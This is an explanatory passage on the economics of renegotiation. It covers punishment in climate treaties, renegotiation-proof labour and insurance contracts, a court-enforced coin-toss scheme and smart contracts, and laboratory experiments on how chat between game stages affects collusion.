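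This result requires stronger assumptions. Every country must face the same marginal cost of cutting emissions, for instance because they trade emissions permits in a well-functioning market. Obligations and the losses from uncontrolled emissions must also be able, in principle, to grow without limit. If both are capped, Heitzig and colleagues say, whether the rule deters large shortfalls depends on the specific costs and benefits and on how much countries value the future.

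### What the punishment depends on

#### Seeing the defection in time

All these models assume that countries observe each other's conduct. Helland and Hovi (2004), in *The Theory of Full International Cooperation*, list Barrett's assumptions, which include that countries see past cuts perfectly and at no cost, and can punish at full strength immediately afterwards. In the ten-country treaty, if a defector had a one-in-ten chance of escaping notice, its expected loss would fall from 2.7 to 2.43, which is less than its gain. Delaying the punishment by a year would have the same effect. Adding a fourth punisher would restore the deterrent, but the four would then prefer to forgive. Heitzig and colleagues' rule handles these problems better, because countries can raise the factor without making forgiveness more attractive.

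#### Countries that differ

In Barrett's model, the countries are identical. Suppose instead that one of the ten pays 5 for a cut and the rest pay 3.5. That country benefits from the treaty, getting 5 a year under full cooperation, but it would get 4 more by defecting. Deterring it would take five punishers, who would each get 5 instead of 6.5 and so would prefer to forgive. At most three countries can credibly threaten to punish it, which is too few. The other nine would have to ask less of it or find another kind of penalty, such as the trade sanctions in the Montreal Protocol.

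#### Defectors who make amends

Like the trader who owes a month of good stock, the defector does not gain by delaying its amends, since by refusing to cut it would gain 2.5 and lose 2.7. Under other punishments, delay can be worthwhile. If two countries stopped cutting for two years, a defector would lose 3.4 in today's terms, more than enough to deter the original offence. But the defector could refuse to make amends in the first year and gain 2.5, while postponing the end of its punishment would lose it only 1.6, so it would refuse every year.

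A defector might also leave for good. If the three punishers refuse to cut for as long as it stays out, it gets 6 a year instead of 6.5, and at a discount factor of 0.9 it loses by leaving. But if the other nine make a new treaty without it, it gets 9 a year without cutting. The three have a reason to refuse that treaty, since they get 6 a year while the dispute lasts and would get 5.5 under the treaty. The other six would go from 2.5 to 5.5, so they have a strong reason to offer the three something to join.

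#### A future that matters

Three punishers deter a government from defecting only if its discount factor is at least 0.83. That factor also reflects the chance that the treaty collapses for unrelated reasons. A government that values next year's payoffs at 0.95 of this year's and sees a 15% chance of such a collapse has an effective discount factor of about 0.81, so it would defect.

If everyone knows when the last year is, no one can punish a defection in that year, so all will defect then. The threat to punish a defection in the year before is then empty too, and cooperation unravels from the end. *Refundable Deposits* (2026) proposes that players build up stakes that they recover by cooperating. Cooperation then holds in a game with a known end, provided the game lasts long enough for the stakes to grow. Some players can even go on cooperating after a defection, though this requires a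 larger final reward. This result is about subgame perfection. Renegotiation raises a further difficulty, because if nobody else receives a forfeited deposit, all the players might as well agree to return it.

In *Preplay Losing Contracts* (2026), players sign contracts before the game that require a defector to pay the others, so the others have a reason not to release the defector. But in a three-player example, two players who defect together pay their fines to each other. Equal fines cancel out, so cooperation is no longer the only equilibrium.

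### When the defector keeps its lead

The calculations so far assume that the game is the same every year. Fujita and Takashima note that this is implausible for climate change, because greenhouse gases accumulate. Kratzsch and colleagues (2012), whose work they describe, let the gases build up and still find that all countries can cooperate when only a limited number punish, and that cooperation is easier for long-lived gases than for short-lived ones. Heitzig and colleagues expect a similar effect from technology, since a country that falls short slows the progress that would have made its later cuts cheaper. The game also changes from year to year in other recent work, such as Harstad's *On International Cooperation* (2024), where countries invest in green technology as well as emit.

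In these cases the lasting consequences of a defection hurt the defector too, or at least don't favour it. A lead does favour the defector. Suppose that a country which skips its cut captures an export market and keeps it, gaining x a year from the following year on. At a discount factor of 0.9 the market is worth 9x today. By defecting, the country now gains 2.5 + 9x and still loses 2.7, so it gains overall whenever x is more than about 0.022, which is a third of one per cent of what it earns each year from full cooperation.

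Patience kept the traders honest, but here it makes the problem worse, because the punishment lasts one year and the lead is permanent. With a discount factor of 0.99, the year of amends reduces the defector's payoff by 2.97 in present value, while a permanent lead of x a year adds 99x. Any x above 0.005 is enough to make defection worthwhile.

The punishment could also last longer, but if the three stop cutting for two years, the defector does slightly better by refusing to make amends, just as it did with two punishers. If they stop forever, the defector has no reason to cut either, so it gets 6 a year plus its lead, the punishers get 6, and the other six get 2.5. All ten would then gain by going back to full cooperation, with the defector keeping its lead, so this punishment fails even the weak test. Heitzig and colleagues' rule could in theory require the defector to make extra cuts equal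 to the whole value of its lead, but for a large lead those cuts might exceed anything a country could deliver in a year.

A big enough lead might also mean that the defector no longer needs the others, so their refusal to cooperate would not hurt it and the repeated game would be over. If defecting brings even a 7.5% chance of this, the expected loss from punishment falls below 2.5, and three punishers are no longer enough to deter defection. A country considering defection then faces something close to a one-time decision, and anything meant to stop it must either work before it gains the lead or be able to take the lead away.

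## Contracts and incentives: why both sides rewrite a deal once it has done its work

A court can make an employer pay a bonus she promised, though no court can hold a country to a climate treaty. A worker who has earned the bonus can sue for it, so the employer gains nothing by refusing to pay. But if both want different terms, they can sign a new contract, and the court will enforce that one instead. Much of contract theory therefore assumes that courts will prevent breach and asks what a contract can achieve when its parties can agree to rewrite it.

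Dewatripont and Maskin (1990), in *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information*, illustrate the difficulty with a teacher who announces a test for Tuesday to make her pupils study on Monday. By Tuesday they have studied, and everyone would rather cancel the test. Pupils who expect this have little reason to study.

### Paying for effort that nobody can see

An employer hires a worker for a project. She sees whether it succeeds but not how hard he works. Economists call the problem of motivating someone whose effort is hidden *moral hazard*. The project succeeds 80% of the time if he works hard and 40% of the time if he slacks. His utility from pay, a measure of his satisfaction, is the square root of his wage, so he dislikes risk. Hard work lowers his utility by 2 units, and he takes the job only if he expects at least 10 units after that loss.

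A flat wage would give him no reason to work hard. Hard work raises the chance of success by 0.4, so success must be worth at least 5 units more to him than failure (0.4 × 5 = 2). The cheapest such contract gives him 13 units on success and 8 on failure, which means wages of 169 and 64. If he works hard, the average wage is 148. He gets the same utility from slacking, but a slightly larger bonus would make him prefer hard work, so we can assume he works hard.

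| | He works hard | He slacks |
|---|---|---|
| His net utility, paid 169 or 64 | 10 | 10 |
| Average wage, paid 169 or 64 | 148 | 106 |
| His net utility, paid a flat 146 | 10.08 | 12.08 |

Once he has worked hard, but before anyone knows the result, the bonus can no longer affect his effort. It only exposes him to risk, which the employer is paying him extra to bear. She offers to replace the bonus with a flat 146. This saves her 2 on average, and he prefers a certain 146 to the gamble, so they sign.

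The worker can foresee this when he chooses how hard to work. If the wage will be 146 whatever happens, his payoff is 12.08 if he slacks and 10.08 if he works hard, so he slacks. The employer then pays 146 for a 40% chance of success, when she could have hired him to slack for a flat 100.

The example depends on a delay between the effort and the result. *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation in Agency Contracts* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1990) analyses a contract that the parties can rewrite during that delay. An executive who chooses a new product, for instance, may wait years to learn how well it sells, and meanwhile only she knows how carefully she chose it.

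### Why effort becomes random

Fudenberg and Tirole show that a contract can make hard work likely but cannot guarantee it. If the employer were sure that the worker had worked hard, she would offer him a flat wage. He would expect that offer and slack off, so she could not have been sure.

Her doubt keeps her from replacing the bonus with a flat 146, because a slacker costs her only 106 on average under the original terms and she would lose money on him. She could instead offer one set of terms for hard workers and another for slackers. Suppose the original contract lets the worker choose, after his effort, between the bonus and a flat 100. A slacker gets 10 units from either, so he takes the flat wage. The employer then offers a slightly safer bonus that pays either 167.70 or 67.24. A hard worker is as satisfied as before, and she saves 0.39 on average. But a slacker would now prefer the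 bonus unless she raised the flat wage to 102.01. The change pays only if there are more than about five hard workers for every slacker.

For very small changes the limit is exactly five to one, so the contract survives if the worker works hard with probability 5/6 or less. In equilibrium he chooses at random whether to work hard, with the probability that is best for the employer. That probability is 5/6 as long as his effort is worth more to her than it costs.

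Suppose a success is worth 270 more to the employer than a failure. Hard work then brings in 108 more on average and adds 48 to the wage bill, a gain of 60. Losing that gain one time in six costs her 10 on average. The worker gets 10 units whether or not the employer can rewrite the contract, so the employer bears the whole loss from a power that she would use only to save money.

Fudenberg and Tirole (1988), in the working paper that preceded the article, show that a worker need not choose his effort by chance. If workers differ slightly in how much they dislike hard work, and the employer cannot tell them apart, each can make a definite choice while she faces roughly the same odds as if they chose at random.

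Paying everyone more can also help protect the bonus from renegotiation. If the worker got 12 net units instead of 10, the contract would survive with six hard workers for every slacker. This works with square-root utility because a better-paid worker needs insurance less, while bribing a slacker to stay on the flat wage costs more. But with these numbers, the employer would overpay only if a success were worth over 4,320 more than a failure, about thirty times the average wage.

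Fudenberg and Tirole suggest that their theory might explain why executives often choose how risky their own pay is. They report that in 1980, 83 of the 100 largest US corporations had stock option plans, which let executives decide when to exercise their options, and only 14 had plans that restricted the sale of shares. This is weak evidence, since they call it a casual impression and firms have other reasons to like options. They concede that their theory cannot explain why fired executives typically forfeit long-term rewards, while some contracts let retiring managers keep theirs.

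### When it is enough to study contracts that last

Fudenberg and Tirole consider only contracts that nobody would rewrite. They justify this with the *renegotiation-proofness principle*. If the employer offers contract A, knowing that she will later replace it with contract B, she could offer B from the start and get the same result. She would not later replace B with some contract C, because if she preferred C and the worker would accept it, she would have replaced A with C instead.

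The principle is consistent with people rewriting contracts. The employer could offer the bonus alone and then, after the worker has chosen his effort, offer to replace it with a flat 100. Slackers would accept, and she would pay them 100 instead of an average of 106. The result is the same as if she had offered the choice in the first contract, so the rewriting does no harm.

#### Who makes the offer

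Fudenberg and Tirole say the argument relies heavily on the employer making the new offer. Wickelgren (2003), in *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation*, notes that Ma (1994) and Matthews (1995) reach the opposite conclusion when the worker makes the offer. The bonus can then survive, and the worker can work hard with certainty.

The employer's suspicion probably explains the difference. A worker who asks to swap his bonus for a flat wage might be a slacker trying to avoid the consequences. If she believes he is, she will refuse any wage above 106, while a hard worker would want at least 144, so neither type of worker gains by asking. But she might instead believe that he has worked hard, and accept. If the bonus must hold under either belief, Fudenberg and Tirole's result applies again.

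#### What the parties can foresee

Dewatripont and Maskin argue that renegotiation can only hurt people who can write a complete contract, because they could have written any helpful change into the original. But Moore and Hart point out in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (1988) that such a contract is often impracticable. The regulator in the filter example could have removed the reason for a waiver by exempting firms whose filters cost too much, but only if it had thought of that and could check the cost.

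Moore and Hart ask whether the parties can fill such gaps by agreeing in advance on a procedure for revising the terms. They find that the parties' ability to cancel the contract and write a new one severely limits what the procedure can do. Agreeing on a procedure therefore doesn't fully make up for being unable to foresee events.

### Contracts meant to impress a rival

The employer and the worker want their contract to hold because they are trying to solve a problem between themselves. Firms also sign contracts to influence outsiders. For example, a firm might promise its workers high severance pay to keep a rival out of its market. The rival would then expect the firm to keep its workers and continue producing a lot if the rival entered, which would make entry unprofitable.

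Suppose that after the rival enters, a surplus worker brings in only 30 but still earns 60, which he could also earn elsewhere. With severance pay of 50, the firm would rather lose 30 by keeping him than pay 50 to dismiss him. But it can offer him 15 to leave. He gains 15, the firm saves 15, and the firm's output falls. A rival that foresees this will enter despite the severance clause.

Dewatripont (1988), in *Commitment through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties*, reaches this conclusion for firms and workers with the same information, but finds that private information can make the threat credible. Suppose only the firm knows whether a surplus worker brings in 30 or 55, which are equally likely. The firm would pay up to 30 to be rid of him if he brings in 30, and up to 5 if he brings in 55. If the worker can name his price, he does better asking for 30, which the firm accepts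 half the time, than 5, which it always accepts. He therefore stays half the time, even though both would gain if he left. A rival facing an even chance of full output may decide not to enter.

Dewatripont notes that private information usually hurts people who want to share risk, but can help those who want to commit against an outsider. This is not necessarily desirable, since the firm's customers would probably have preferred the competition.

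Building a factory can be a more durable threat to competitors than signing a contract, because the owner cannot get the money back by agreeing with someone to undo the investment. *Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments* (2024) makes this contrast and notes that earlier work on using debt or managers' pay to influence competitors mostly ignored renegotiation.

Gerratana and Koçkesen, in *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts under Asymmetric Information*, extend the question to any contract with a third party, including one that commits a government to an inflation target or a budget deficit. In two-stage games where everyone can see the contract, they find that the player who moves second can get the best payoff available from any response that survives renegotiation and gives nobody a reason to misreport what they know. The contract can influence the rival only by threatening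 actions that its own parties would not agree to change.

### What the parties learn as they go

One party's private information protects a deal from renegotiation only until the other party learns it. *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics* (Hart and Tirole, 1988) studies a seller who does not know how much a buyer values what she sells. Suppose she sells a machine that costs her nothing to make, and she thinks there is a three in five chance that the buyer would pay 10 and a two in five chance that he would pay only 4. A firm price of 10 would earn her 6 on average, and a price of 4 would earn her 4, so she wants to commit to 10.

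If the buyer refuses a high price, the seller will suspect that he would pay only 4, and both would then gain from a lower price. A buyer who would pay 10 therefore has a reason to wait. The seller could promise in a long-term contract never to cut the price, but the buyer would release her from that promise. Hart and Tirole find that if the two can renegotiate, the outcome of the best long-term contract she can write is closely related to the outcome with no commitment.

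Dewatripont and Maskin describe a similar problem in an insurance contract. A firm insures itself against a bad market, but only the firm can tell whether its market is bad. The insurer pays if, for two years, the firm employs far fewer people than it would like, say 50 instead of 80. A firm with a good market would lose too much by doing this, so low employment proves that the market is bad.

After a year of low employment, the insurer knows the market is bad, and both it and the firm would gain if the firm went back to 80 employees. But a firm with a good market would then need only one year of low employment to make a false claim look honest, and the payout might exceed the profit it lost that year. Dewatripont (1989) analyses the same problem in contracts between firms and their workers.

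The parties can respond by learning less. If firms with good markets sometimes make false claims, a year of low employment no longer proves that a firm's market is bad, and the insurer would have to pay more to change the terms. Or they can make it impossible for the firm to change its employment in the second year, which leaves nothing to renegotiate. Dewatripont and Maskin call this a value to rigidity, though rigidity does harm if conditions change unexpectedly.

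They also show that the insurer may do better not to see the firm's first-year decisions. The parties might deliberately leave out a monitoring or accounting system that would have let them see when to rewrite the deal. In the wage example, too, the bonus holds up only because the employer does not know whether the worker slacked. These cases are a reason to be cautious about the common advice that more transparency makes agreements stronger. Transparency helps against breach, but it can also let the parties see exactly what they would gain by releasing each other.

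#### A lender who has run out of money

Another way to stop the parties from rewriting a deal is to deny them the means. Dewatripont and Maskin describe a lender who faces good projects, which repay after a year, and bad ones, which need a second loan. Suppose a bad project needs a loan of 1 in each of two years and returns 1.5 at the end. Lending 2 to get back 1.5 loses money, so the lender would like to deter such projects by refusing second loans.

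After the first year, the first loan is gone, and a second loan of 1 would bring in 1.5. The lender therefore makes the second loan, and owners of bad projects, expecting this, apply for the first. If the lender has no money left, the owner must find a new lender who knows less about the project. The original lender can use its knowledge to take some of the profit, so refinancing becomes less attractive and less likely.

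Dewatripont and Maskin suggest that this may help explain why centralised economies tend to keep unprofitable enterprises alive. However, spreading credit among several lenders also discourages slow but worthwhile projects.

### Paying an outsider to stand in the way

The employer and the worker could agree to pay a third person 1,000 if they ever rewrite the bonus, but this would not stop them. Like the man who took the house buyer's bet, the third person gets nothing if they leave the contract alone, so he would waive the penalty for 1, however large it was. Rewriting the bonus saves them up to 4 (the difference between 148 and the 144 that a hard worker would accept), so they could pay him and still gain.

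Like Schelling, Dewatripont and Maskin rely on an outsider with a reputation to protect. The employer loses 10 per project because she cannot rule out rewriting the contract, so she would pay up to 10 for a reliable outsider. If he charges 1 a month and his discount factor is 0.9, his future fees are worth 9 today. That is more than the 4 he could get by selling his consent, so he has reason to refuse.

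The employer and the worker would also know at once if the outsider gave in, since they would be the ones bribing him. The worker would then slack on the next project, and the employer would have no reason to pay the outsider another fee. The prospect of losing future fees stops deterring the outsider if he expects to retire, or if the parties can offer him as much as his whole business is worth. It works best when the parties gain little from rewriting any single contract compared with what the outsider earns from many.

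### A coin that only the worker sees

In *Mediated Renegotiation*, Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz (2025) propose a contract that makes it expensive for the employer to suggest a change. The original contract includes a "mediator", a procedure through which the worker can send a private message and receive a private reply. They find that in Fudenberg and Tirole's model, the worker is certain to work hard under this contract.

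Under this procedure, the bonus of 169 and 64 would stand if the employer made no new offer. If she makes one, the worker can report it privately before he answers her. A coin is then tossed, and only he sees the result. Heads reduces his utility under the original contract by 2 units, and tails raises it by 2. He then decides whether to accept her offer. The table shows what happens if she offers a flat 146 to a worker who has worked hard.

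| Coin | Original contract now pays | Its average cost | Worker's answer | Employer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 121 or 36 | 104 | accepts 146 | 146 |
| Tails | 225 or 100 | 200 | refuses | 200 on average |

The employer pays 173 on average instead of 148. She could offer less, since a worker who gets heads would accept anything above a flat 100, but she would still pay about 150 on average, so she does better to keep the bonus. The worker expects no offer and has no reason to slack, and nobody ever tosses the coin. This works only if the swing is large enough. If it were only 1 unit, her best offer would cost 147 on average, and she would make it.

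The coin toss works only if the worker sees the result before answering the employer's offer. He can then accept when the old contract has become unfavorable to him and refuse when it has become generous. In Fudenberg and Tirole's model, the worker protects the bonus by sometimes slacking, which wastes effort. Here, a result known only to the worker protects it without any loss, because the coin is tossed only if the employer makes an offer.

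The scheme resembles the rule in Safronov and Strulovici's model that rewards a player for refusing a proposal. Here, though, a court enforces the reward, so it does not depend on anyone treating the proposal as an offence.

#### What the scheme assumes

In *Self-Revealing Renegotiation*, which replaces the earlier paper, Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz (2026) drop the word "mediator" and claim that the scheme needs only a court, not a trusted third party. The scheme also has several other requirements.

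The worker must be able to report the offer between hearing it and answering. The 2025 version relied partly on the legal protection against duress, which lets people seek advice before they sign. The 2026 version argues that the original contract gives him the right to report, and the employer cannot remove that right without his consent. It is in his interest to report at the right moment, so the court does not need to check when he did.

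The employer must not learn the worker's message or the result of the coin toss while she can still bargain. If she knew his message, she could offer a good flat wage only to a worker who had not reported her, and he would keep quiet and accept. But if the original contract takes effect, the message and the result must become public so that a court can check that she paid the right amount. If the worker accepts her offer instead, neither is ever revealed.

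Attar and colleagues also assume that the two sides need each other's consent to change the contract, and that a new contract replaces the old one. They extend the result to unlimited rounds of offers. They also extend it to offers made by the worker, in a version where the employer has a separate private channel. In 2025 they described a version for a seller with private information about her costs. In 2026 they saw no reason why the idea should not apply to such cases, but left a full analysis to later work.

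Someone must also want to adopt the scheme. The employer would, because rewriting the contract costs her 10 per project, but parties who don't mind if a rule fails would not.

### Programs that nobody can change

The employer and the worker could rewrite their deal even if it were a smart contract that nobody could alter. A smart contract is a program that makes payments automatically on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single person controls. The two could leave the program running and sign an ordinary contract alongside it. The worker would hand back 23 if the program paid him 169, and the employer would pay him another 82 if it paid him 64, so he would end up with 146 either way.

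The same side contract defeats the basic version of the coin scheme. The extra terms apply only if the old contract pays 169 or 64, so the worker gains by not reporting the offer. Attar and colleagues respond with a contract that pays the same amount after every failure, whatever the worker reported, and varies the payment only after a success. The employer then can't tell from the payment after a failure whether the worker reported her offer. They say this restores the result for a common family of utility functions, which includes the square root.

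They also use smart contracts to run the coin scheme. Current smart contracts cannot reply privately, so the coin toss is public and the worker has two ways to report an offer. Heads is good for him with one, and tails with the other. The employer sees the coin but not which report he chose. The worker records his message in scrambled form, using a hash function that nobody can practically reverse, and later reveals a key that proves what he wrote.

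The key creates a difficulty, because if the worker can prove his message to the court, he can presumably also prove it to the employer. She could then offer him a flat 146 on condition that he shows her he did not report the offer, and he would gain by agreeing. Secret ballots deal with a similar problem by making it hard for voters to prove how they voted, so nobody can safely buy their votes. The coin scheme seems to need the same protection, which it lacks if the worker can unlock his message whenever he likes.

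The program also needs to be told whether the project succeeded. Attar and colleagues suggest that the employer could report the result, but acknowledge that only the threat of a court would keep her honest. In their 2025 sample program, the coin toss depends on whether the clock shows an odd or an even second when she reports, so she could time her report to get the outcome she wants. In the 2026 version, they recommend a source of randomness that anyone can verify.

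The parties can also stop a program by emptying the accounts it pays from, as Attar and colleagues noted in 2025. To prevent that, the employer would have to lock up enough money for the largest possible payment, 225 in the example, for the whole length of the contract. Many smart contracts also contain an emergency stop or a way to replace their code so that their designers can fix mistakes, and whoever controls those functions can release the parties from the contract.

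## Laboratory experiments on renegotiation

Renegotiation theory predicts that people will drop a threat that would hurt them all, and that such a threat therefore deters nobody. Experimenters can test this by paying people to play a game in which cooperation depends on such a threat, and letting some of them talk after someone cheats. If the theory is right, the players who can talk should cooperate less. Andersson and Wengström (2012), in *Credible Communication and Cooperation*, found that talk at that stage weakened cooperation, but Cooper and Kühn (2014), in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, found that cooperation increased.

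### A pricing game with two periods

In Cooper and Kühn's game, two players take the roles of competing firms. Each chooses a low, medium or high price, sees what the other chose, and then chooses again. The tables show the row player's earnings in units, with 130 units worth one dollar.

| First period | Other chooses low | Other chooses medium | Other chooses high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 15 | 54 | 54 |
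| Medium | −24 | 45 | 114 |
| High | −24 | −24 | 60 |

| Second period | Other chooses low | Other chooses medium | Other chooses high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30 | 56 | 56 |
| Medium | 4 | 90 | 96 |
| High | 4 | 4 | 120 |

In the first period, the firm with the lower price takes the whole market. If both charge the high price, each earns 60, but either could earn 114 by switching to the medium price, which would leave the other with a loss of 24. If the game ended after this period, both would charge the low price and earn 15.

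The second table represents the rest of a long relationship. If both players expect any one of the three prices, neither gains by choosing a different one. Each earns 30 if both choose the low price, 90 if both choose the medium price and 120 if both choose the high price.

The players can therefore collude on a high price in the first period if they agree to charge the low price in the second period after any cheating. An honest player then earns 60 + 120 = 180, and a cheat earns 114 + 30 = 144. Threatening to charge the medium price would not deter cheating, because a cheat would earn 114 + 90 = 204.

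After someone has cheated, both players earn 30 if they carry out the threat and 120 if they ignore it. Cooper and Kühn's game has no punishment like the traders' month of amends, because the two players always earn the same at any price they both expect. They designed it this way to make the theory's prediction as stark as possible. The theory predicts that if the players can talk between the periods, they will agree on the high price whatever has happened. A cheat would then earn 114 + 120 = 234, so neither player would charge the high price in the first period.

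### Talking before the game and halfway through

Cooper and Kühn recruited 346 students at Case Western Reserve University. Each played 20 rounds of the two-period game, with a new, randomly chosen partner each round. The instructions labeled the prices with letters, so nothing about the game suggested a cartel.

Nobody could send messages in the first ten rounds, and collusion collapsed. In round 1, 44% of players chose the low price in the first period and 12% chose the high price. By round 10, 86% chose the low price and 4% the high price. Players had good reason to give up on high prices. In round 1, those who began with the high price earned an average of 34 units over the two periods, while those who began with the low price earned 98.

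From round 11, the rules differed between five groups. Players in one group still could not communicate. Those in another could suggest first-period prices from a menu. Those in a third could also use the menu to suggest second-period prices, including different prices to charge if the pair broke its agreement, which allowed threats. Players in the last two groups could type whatever they liked to each other before the first period, and one of these groups could do so again between the periods. The table gives the percentage of players in each group who chose the high price in the first period.

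| Messages allowed from round 11 | Players | Round 11 | Round 17 | Round 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Menu of first-period prices | 68 | 37 | 6 | 4 |
| Menu of prices for both periods | 74 | 49 | 15 | 12 |
| Free chat beforehand | 64 | 70 | 42 | 72 |
| Free chat beforehand and halfway | 76 | 82 | 84 | 88 |

Letting subjects send messages from a menu raised prices only briefly. When subjects could chat freely beforehand, collusion fell for several rounds and then recovered. Cooper and Kühn report in their appendix that both changes are statistically significant at the 1% level. When subjects could chat a second time, collusion did not fall.

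The 88% in the bottom row needs some caution because it comes from a single session. Cooper and Kühn stopped every session after two hours, which ended the other two sessions with a second chat after 16 and 18 rounds. But in the rounds that all 76 players completed, between 78% and 84% chose the high price. Over rounds 11 to 20 as a whole, collusion was significantly higher with the second chat than without it, although the difference was not significant in rounds 11 and 12. The theory implies that the second chat should have destroyed collusion.

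### Which messages stopped people cheating

Almost every pair with free chat agreed on first-period prices, usually that both would choose the high price. Cooper and Kühn count a player as cheating if he agreed to the high price and then chose a lower one. To find out what made players keep their agreements, they had two assistants, who did not know the hypotheses, sort the messages into categories.

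When players could chat only beforehand, those who received an explicit threat of the low price were 26 percentage points less likely to cheat. Players who sent such a threat were 40 points less likely to cheat, and players who promised to be trustworthy were 19 points less likely. Receiving a promise made no detectable difference. Players who already plan to keep the agreement may be more inclined to threaten or promise, so the figures for senders don't show that sending a message changed anyone's behaviour. The figure for receiving a threat is better evidence, and it stayed between 22 and 29 points when Cooper and Kühn compared each player's choices only with the same player's choices in other rounds.

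Threats did not cause the initial burst of collusion, since players received only four of them in the first two rounds of chat. They became more common later, when collusion recovered. They also worked by making cheating unprofitable, as the theory of repeated games would suggest. Cheating reduced earnings by about 28 units on average among players who had sent or received a threat or had made a promise, but raised them by about 24 among the others. The first group cheated on 14% of agreements and the others on 36%.

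Players who used the menu could make the same threat but rarely did. Nine-tenths of their explicit threats named the medium price, a punishment so mild that cheating was still more profitable than honesty. Players who received a threat cheated 65% of the time, slightly more often than those who received none. Cooper and Kühn later let players take several turns choosing from the menu. More pairs reached agreement, but collusion was no more common. In free chat, nobody threatened the medium price. It is not clear why people choose better threats when they write their own, but researchers who test commitments with a fixed list of promises may underestimate what people can do in conversation.

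### Forgiving the money but not the offence

The second chat let players renegotiate as the theory predicts. After one player had cheated, at least one of the two proposed the high price for the second period in 89% of conversations. Both players chose it 64% of the time when someone had proposed it, compared with 14% when nobody had. Victims of cheating returned to the high price 65% of the time with a second chat and 45% without one. In the last five rounds, those rates were 75% and 39%.

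A player who cheats gains 54 units but loses 90 if both players then charge the low price, so the threat deters him only if he expects that outcome at least 60% of the time. Players punished cheating much less often than that. Among players who had a second chat, cheating earned an average of 10 units more than honesty in rounds 11 and 12, and 35 more in rounds 15 and 16. Under the theory, players should have noticed this and started to cheat, but cheating stayed rare.

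Cooper and Kühn think that players wanted to avoid being told off. When one player had cheated, 73% of the victims reproached the cheat, often in language that the instructions had forbidden. One example was "you know, they shoot you for that in Texas." Nearly half of the conversations after cheating included an apology.

This explanation fits the theory better than it first appears to. Charging the low price costs the victim up to 90 units, so she has a reason to call off that punishment. Reproaching the cheat costs her no money and she may enjoy it, so the cheat has little to offer her for keeping quiet. As with the traders' month of amends, she would rather carry out the punishment than forgo it. The error would then lie in including only money in the theory's payoffs.

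Some details support this reading. Among players with a second chat, those who received a vague threat, one that did not specify the punishment, were 25 percentage points less likely to cheat. Vague threats had no such effect on players who could chat only beforehand. A vague threat could well mean a scolding, which is possible only in a second chat.

But the evidence that reproach deters cheating is indirect. Cooper and Kühn divide the 76 players into 56 who never received a reproach, who cheated on 2% of their agreements, and 20 who did, who cheated on 49%. Since victims reproach people for cheating, the two groups would differ in this way even if nobody minded a reproach. The 20 still cheated on 52% of agreements after their first reproach, so if reproach deterred anyone, it was probably the players who never received one. Those players reproached others in 80% of the cases where someone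 cheated them, and Cooper and Kühn infer from this that they would have disliked being reproached themselves.

Players may also have been reluctant to cheat someone they were about to talk to, whatever that person would say. Reproach was also partly tied to money, because 42% of the victims who reproached the cheat also moved away from the high price, compared with 22% of those who did not.

Cooper and Kühn also gave players who used the menu a second message between the periods, which let them suggest a new second-period price but not scold anyone. Collusion did not change compared with the menu alone. This suggests that the second chat helped because of what people could say in it. The result is weaker evidence on whether renegotiation does harm, because collusion under the menu was already collapsing.

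### An experiment that supports the theory

Andersson and Wengström's game also has two stages, a prisoner's dilemma followed by a coordination game. In the coordination game, players do best by matching each other's choice, and one match is better for both than the other. They can sustain cooperation in the dilemma by threatening to settle on the worse match if anyone cheats. Some players could send messages only before the dilemma, while others could also send them between the two stages.

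Messages sent beforehand raised cooperation significantly when players could not talk again, and the effect was significantly smaller when they could. In an earlier version of the paper, *More Communication, Less Cooperation*, Andersson and Wengström (2007) reported that these messages had a significant effect only when players could not talk halfway through. Wengström's thesis, *Communication in Games and Decision Making under Risk* (2007), includes this joint work. Wengström adds there that players cooperated less in the first stage when they could talk again, and describes this as "some support" for the theory.

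Cooper and Kühn point out that Andersson and Wengström's players had only a limited set of messages, so victims could not reproach anyone. That could explain why talking again did not help, but not why it did harm. When Cooper and Kühn added a second message to a menu, it made no difference.

The coordination game may explain the rest. In Cooper and Kühn's game, only about a quarter of the pairs who could make a threat from the menu did so. Most of those threats named the medium price, which was too mild to deter cheating, so renegotiation had little to undermine. Andersson and Wengström's players could threaten only one bad outcome, which was harsh enough to sustain cooperation, so a second round of messages would have undermined a threat that worked. If this is right, the two experiments do not contradict each other, and talk between the stages harms cooperation when people have made an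 effective threat and cannot express anger. Running Andersson and Wengström's game with free chat would test this.

#### When talking is expensive

Wengström's thesis describes another experiment he ran with Andersson, in which two firms repeatedly set prices and the firm with the lower price took the whole market. Some pairs could communicate for free and others had to pay. Prices were significantly higher when firms had to pay. This may be because firms that must pay to talk would rather fight a price war than negotiate their way out of it, which makes the threat of a price war credible.

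Wengström notes that this matters for competition law. Courts often use records of conversations between firms as evidence of a cartel, so the legal risk acts like a fee on each conversation. A law against talking might therefore help a cartel keep its members in line, though it also makes the cartel harder to set up. However, Andersson and Wengström show that the explanation depends on firms being able to choose any price at all. If prices move in steps, as they do in any real currency, renegotiation no longer rules out any of the relevant outcomes. They designed the two-stage game to test the idea more directly.

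Even when people cannot renegotiate, giving them more ways to communicate or commit does not always help them cooperate. Camera, Casari and Bigoni (2011) had strangers make public statements before playing an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. Some forms of communication did not increase efficient cooperation, and some reduced it. To the researchers' surprise, cooperation fell when players could publicly commit to an action.

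### Resentment when people revise a contract

The employer and the worker who rewrote his bonus also assumed that only money mattered. Researchers have also tested whether people resent a change to a contract. Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2015), in *How Do Informal Agreements and Revision Shape Contractual Reference Points?*, start from the idea that a contract shapes what each party feels entitled to, and that a party who gets less performs grudgingly. They found that this pattern persists when the parties can revise their terms. The option to revise also changed how people judged the outcome, even when nobody used it. Bartling and Schmidt (2015), in *Reference Points, Social Norms, and Fairness in Contract Renegotiations*, compared bargaining over an existing contract with the same bargaining without one, and found that sellers asked for smaller markups when there was a contract.

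Resentment of this kind protects a party when the other wants a concession from it. It should protect a commitment much less when both parties want to drop it, because neither would feel that the other had taken anything away. The worker who accepts a flat wage in place of his bonus is pleased with the change.

### Students playing for cents

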